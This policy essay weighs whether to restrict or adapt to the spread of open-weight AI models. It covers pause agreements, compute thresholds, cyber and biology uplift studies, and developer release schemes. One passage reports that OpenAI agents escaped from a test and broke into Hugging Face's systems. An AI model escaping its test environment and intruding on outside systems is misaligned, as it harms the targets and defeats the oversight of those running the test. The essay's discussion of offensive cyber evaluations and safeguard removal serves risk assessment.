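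Much less is known about Falcon-H1R. TII's January 2026 announcement of the 7B reasoning model focused mainly on its speed and its results in mathematics and coding. Whether TII also tested it for dangerous abilities is unconfirmed. The model is small and much weaker than others that anyone can download, so the danger is probably low. But TII signed a promise to assess such risks and explain how, and a published framework would show whether it had done so.

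### Whether an agreement to slow down would hold

Proposals made in 2026 would have the leading companies, or the American and Chinese governments, slow the development of the most capable models. An obvious objection is that other developers are only months behind and would overtake anyone who stopped.

The objection is right about some developers and probably wrong about others. A short lag shows that a developer can reproduce what the leaders have done, but not that it could have done it first. MBZUAI, for example, has relied heavily on other developers' work. If the leaders stopped, it might catch up within a year, but it would then have nobody ahead to learn from.

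Suppose a copier has drawn level and its compute stays fixed. In a normal year the leaders' compute grows about fivefold and efficiency improves about sixfold, a combined gain of 30. Without the leaders' research, suppose efficiency improves only threefold a year. The copier would then need

ln 30 / ln 3 ≈ 3.1 years

to make one normal year's progress beyond the frontier. The threefold rate is a guess, but a pause that lasted three years would give governments a lot of time.

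Developers who can increase their compute and do their own research, including the best Chinese companies, are a much bigger threat to an agreement. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese developers could catch up within four to eight months, based on current estimates of their lag. The American companies would then have to let them take the lead or resume work. An agreement between the United States and China would be more durable because the two countries have most of the computing power for advanced models.

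Each additional party that can reach the frontier makes an agreement more fragile. If each party independently had a 95 percent chance of complying in a given year, the chance that all would comply would be 90 percent with two parties, 74 percent with six and 54 percent with twelve. In practice the decisions would be linked, since a party is more likely to cheat if it suspects the others, and inspections would reduce that suspicion. This calculation should exclude states that can only copy frontier models, however many there are.

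Few states could join the group soon. Stanford HAI counts 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers in China and 41 in North America, compared with three in the Middle East and North Africa and two in South Asia. These figures leave out private clusters, which hold most of the world's capacity, and don't account for the supercomputers' size.

The UAE is close to the boundary. G42's licensed chips would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but G42 might not have the researchers to use them well. Japan may be in a similar position when Noetra's data centre opens in 2028. Both countries depend on American chips, so the US government could make compliance a condition of new licences. That would give it little control over chips already delivered, beyond the terms of the original licences.

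The lower the limit on training compute, the more states would have to take part. In 2025, researchers at the non-profit MIRI drafted an international agreement that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Falcon-180B, K2-V2, Apertus and two of the K2 Horizon models would have exceeded that limit, and Solar Open 2 would have been just under it. A limit that low needs the consent of every country with a few thousand chips, and inspectors would have to find training runs that could fit in an ordinary data centre.

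A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would affect only a few developers, and their data centres are hard to hide. But if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, after two years the same capability would need only about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to what the K2 Horizon flagship used. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the same drop would take a little over three years. By then the parties would have to lower the limit and persuade dozens of other governments to accept it.

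## Limiting the spread or preparing for it

Falling training costs make it harder to limit how capable a state's models become and to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists and criminals. Under a policy of non-proliferation, governments still try to keep these abilities from such groups by controlling chips, weights and access to models. Under a policy of adaptation, they assume that the abilities will spread and use the time before then to strengthen society's defences.

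### The case for non-proliferation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that threats of retaliation can restrain a state but not a terrorist group. Governments therefore have to limit what such groups are able to do. Hendrycks runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They propose controls at several points:

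- Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence for each buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the owner had declared. Software on the chip could estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres and shut it down in the wrong country.
- AI companies would vet their staff and protect weights and research from theft.
- Companies that offer a model as a service would filter requests and verify customers' identities. Governments would test these safeguards, and developers would share liability for serious misuse.

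Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect companies to keep secrets from a superpower's spies, because that would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They worry more about publication, which gives a model to everyone at once, and suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist. Under this ban, the UAE could still train such a model, but MBZUAI could not release it as it released K2 Horizon.

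No control has to be perfect, because each one stops some attempts that the others miss. Delay is also valuable when one successful attack could kill a very large number of people.

### The case for adaptation

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier but rejects indefinite non-proliferation as the answer. Toner works at CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

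Her argument depends on what a policy is trying to control. A government that wants to limit the most advanced models can watch the few developers with enormous data centres. But terrorists don't need the best model, only one good enough for their attack. The cost of reaching that fixed level of capability keeps falling, so the controls have to cover more people and smaller machines every year. They become more intrusive and less effective.

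Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help power companies and hospitals secure their systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for reducing the harm from a given amount of spread, partly because development gets harder to control as the number of developers grows.

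The buffer could fail. Toner warns that several threats might arrive together, or that someone might find a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no time to prepare. The same would be true if an open-weight model were the first to reach a dangerous capability. Defenders in small states may also lack access to the closed model that first shows a dangerous capability, as happened in India and Singapore when Anthropic limited access to Mythos.

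The two policies overlap. Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for a while because this lengthens the buffer. Hendrycks and colleagues write that non-proliferation is "not a permanent solution" but gives governments time to build resilience. Supporters of the two policies disagree mainly about how long controls can hold and how much intrusion the delay justifies.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

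Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to enriched uranium. Both are hard to make and largely determine what their owner can build. But a bomb needs roughly as much uranium as it did decades ago, while the training compute needed for a given AI capability may fall sixfold a year. Nuclear inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for one bomb. If that amount fell at the same rate, about three grams would be enough after five years.

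A bigger difference is that copying a model requires only a download, while each new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium. Downloading the K2 Horizon flagship, which is 758 gigabytes, would take less than two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Satellites can spot a huge data centre, much as they can spot an enrichment plant, and inspectors can count its chips, but neither is likely to find a single server running a downloaded model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says that even nuclear enforcement required an international inspectorate, military confrontation and decades of diplomacy, and was possible only because enriched uranium is a real physical bottleneck.

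Civilian and military uses are also easier to separate for nuclear technology than for AI. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent, while weapons normally need around 90 percent. There is no comparable threshold for AI models that find software flaws. The same model can help an owner repair the flaws or an attacker exploit them, so a ban would take it from both.

Governments can sometimes recover nuclear material. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an American programme helped to secure the uranium and chemical weapons left in Russia. Nobody can recover or secure model weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. This is a strong argument for care before publication, and a reason to expect little from controls afterwards.

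The comparison therefore fits the training of frontier models fairly well but fits the use of published ones badly. It also works better for biological attacks than for cyberattacks. Someone who wants to make a virus still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and governments can watch those even if they can't watch the model.

### What an open model adds to an attacker's tools

A model may give dangerous advice without making an attack any more likely, if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Its marginal risk is the extra harm it causes beyond what existing tools already make possible. A simple version is

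added harm = N (p₁ − p₀) h,

where N is the number of attempted attacks, p₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with existing tools, p₁ is the chance with the new model as well, and h is the harm from a success. An easier tool may also tempt more people to try, which raises N.

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some attack and 1 percent succeed. A new open model that raises the rate to 1.2 percent adds two successful attacks a year. If another free model had already raised the rate to 1.2 percent, an equally good model from the UAE would add none. By this measure, most new entrants' releases do little harm, because stronger Chinese models are already available.

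This reasoning is weak because p₀ rises with every release. If ten models in a row each raised the success rate by a fifth, it would go from 1 percent to 6.2 percent, or from ten attacks a year to 62. Yet every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added about ten attacks a year or fewer. A release policy therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with the models already out.

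Supporters of openness also use marginal risk to criticise restrictions. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that, within weeks of Mythos, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results from older open-weight models. If so, Anthropic's restrictions protected less than they seemed to. But confirming a flaw is much easier when the right piece of code has been pointed out than finding it in a large program. The result would be strong evidence only if the older models had searched as widely as Mythos, without hints.

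### How long cyber defenders have

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the buffer for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which compares two Chinese open-weight models with closed models released earlier.

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. It also had the models attack simulated networks from start to finish. In one of these, a company network of about 20 machines, a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model generally tried it ten times.

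| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Company network | Cost of one network attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

An attempt with either Opus model cost about $85. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

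The seven-month figure is less certain because AISI had only a few simulated networks, none with human defenders or alarms. AISI also did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. The estimate does not show how long open developers will take to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large gains in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3 and found it to be the best open-weight model so far at offensive cyber tasks but well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 came out in July, about three months after Mythos Preview, so that result is compatible with a lag of four to seven months.

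Whether four to seven months is enough depends on how fast the defender repairs flaws. Suppose a frontier model reveals a set of flaws to everyone who needs to repair them. An organisation that halves its unrepaired flaws every two months would have 25 percent left after four months and 9 percent after seven. One that needs four months to halve them, as a hospital might, would have 50 percent left after four months and 30 percent after seven. The shorter lag therefore hurts slow organisations most, and governments could gain a lot by helping them make repairs faster.

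### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on biological misuse comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

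For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to choose their own materials. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
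|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close (P = 0.059). The group with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

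The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group to finish the central tasks, but far fewer did, so the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The trial is also weak evidence about today's models. GPT-5 was available only for its last two weeks, and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index by January 2026. Anyone can now download models that are more capable overall than those most participants used. Newer systems can also work through long tasks with specialised biology software, and people have become better at using them. But the trial left out several obstacles a real attacker would face, such as setting up a laboratory and obtaining the materials.

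Results from written tests are more worrying. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions and giving advice on laboratory problems. But a model can do well on such tests and still be of limited help to a beginner who can't tell whether the cells in a dish look healthy. Hong and colleagues conclude that governments need to keep repeating physical experiments. A new trial would be especially useful if it included a third group with only open-weight models, because their trial compared AI with the internet and did not compare different models.

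### What developers can do before release

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a developer that releases weights openly has to make its most important safety decisions before release.

Testing is the most basic precaution, and many developers skip it or keep the results private. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family followed all four of the evaluation practices they proposed, and most followed none. An October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, found published safety tests for 3.6 percent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. The American government has a voluntary review of new models, but MacCarthy (2026),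 in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that it apparently excludes open-weight ones. This seems backwards, because a company can still correct a closed model after release.

Developers can also release a model in stages. They might give it first to people who repair software, then offer it as a monitored service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends basing release decisions on a model's capabilities.

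DeepSeek recently described such a system. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the company would test every model it planned to publish without the protections of its online service. The tests would cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. In each area, the model would fall into one of three levels:

| Level | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
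|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best existing open-weight model | Routine evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further analysis against fixed red lines |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Documented proof of a sufficient safety margin |

Inc. Russia reports that an L2 model would also need approval from an internal ethics committee, and that DeepSeek could delay an L3 model or limit some of its abilities. The scheme uses marginal risk at L1 and fixed limits above it, which partly deals with the problem of a rising p₀. But DeepSeek would judge its own models. The document also disappeared from the company's website on 4 December, the day after it was published, and it is unclear whether it is still company policy.

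Another method is to remove dangerous material from the training text so the model never learns it. In 2025 researchers at AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, trained models of about 7 billion parameters without text on the more dangerous parts of biology. The models kept their other abilities and were hard to retrain on the missing material, though they could still use it if someone put it in the prompt.

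Filtering should work better for biology than for hacking. Most users never need advanced virology, but attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as writing it. Filtering is also easiest for developers who train from scratch. MBZUAI could have removed passages from K2 Horizon's training data, whereas AI Singapore built on Nvidia's Nemotron and had to accept what that model had already learned. A developer that uses synthetic text would have to check that text too, because the model that generated it may have reproduced the filtered material.

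### The case for publishing

Restricting open models also has drawbacks for safety. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Microsoft has a commercial interest in open models because it rents out computers that run them. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes the opposite view from Guillaume Princen, head of international business at Anthropic, which sells closed models. He said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition".

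The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the industry letter. OpenAI agents running on closed models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A software executive quoted by Cybernews said Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to a sufficiently capable closed one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* makes the related point that the guardrails on closed models can stop defenders from using them to find and repair flaws.

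Open weights also help researchers. AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research, even though it warns about the risks of releasing them. However, access doesn't guarantee that anyone will check for flaws. The Tony Blair Institute describes the Log4j incident of 2021, when a flaw in a small piece of open-source software that anyone could have read endangered governments and banks around the world. Model weights are harder to inspect than code because they are billions of numbers with no explanation of what each one does.

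The competitive benefits of open models are easier to demonstrate. Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 percent when it moved 2,000 engineers from American closed models to Chinese open ones. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, lists other benefits, including a larger role for developers with few resources and the ability to use a model without sharing data with another company. For a small state, keeping its data private and knowing that a foreign country or company can't cut off its access probably matter more than lower prices.

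Older models can provide some of these benefits. Researchers can study them, and ministries can run services on them. A six-month delay for the few models that cross a dangerous threshold would sacrifice much less than a general ban, and defenders could get early access during the delay.

### What would persuade a small state to withhold a model

Withholding a model delays a dangerous capability only until somebody else publishes an equivalent. K2 Horizon was about eleven weeks behind the best Chinese open-weight models on general ability, so keeping it private would probably have delayed nothing. If it had been eleven weeks ahead in some dangerous area, MBZUAI could have given defenders up to eleven more weeks by withholding it. Under DeepSeek's scheme, K2 Horizon would be an L1 model unless it was unusually strong in one of the four areas.

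The decision therefore matters most for the leading Chinese developers, and their government has not settled its position. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and controllability. If Beijing continued to allow publication at any level of capability, a small state would have little reason to hold back. A common rule might be possible, since the United States and China both have reason to fear terrorists. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese experts on whether their governments could cooperate against terrorist misuse of AI.

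Warnings about global catastrophe may not persuade the new entrants. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance found that debates on AI sovereignty rarely focus on such risks, and that many governments see them as remote compared with economic needs and secure access to AI. When the US government suspended Fable 5, the reaction abroad was mostly about American control rather than what the model could do.

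Evidence that a model endangers the state itself should be more persuasive. MBZUAI already tests whether its models refuse harmful requests about Emirati institutions and infrastructure. Before publishing its next model, it could remove the refusals and have a team use the model to try to attack a copy of an Emirati hospital or power network. A successful attack would show the government that the model could be used against institutions and infrastructure it already cares about.

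A state would also want something in return for withholding a model, because it would lose users and prestige. The most useful offer would be to give its defenders early access to the best closed models, which would let it use the adaptation buffer that it now largely misses. This resembles the bargain with Washington in the Stanford memo, but a contract with several companies might be more credible than one government's promise. If all the companies were American, an export order could still override the contract.
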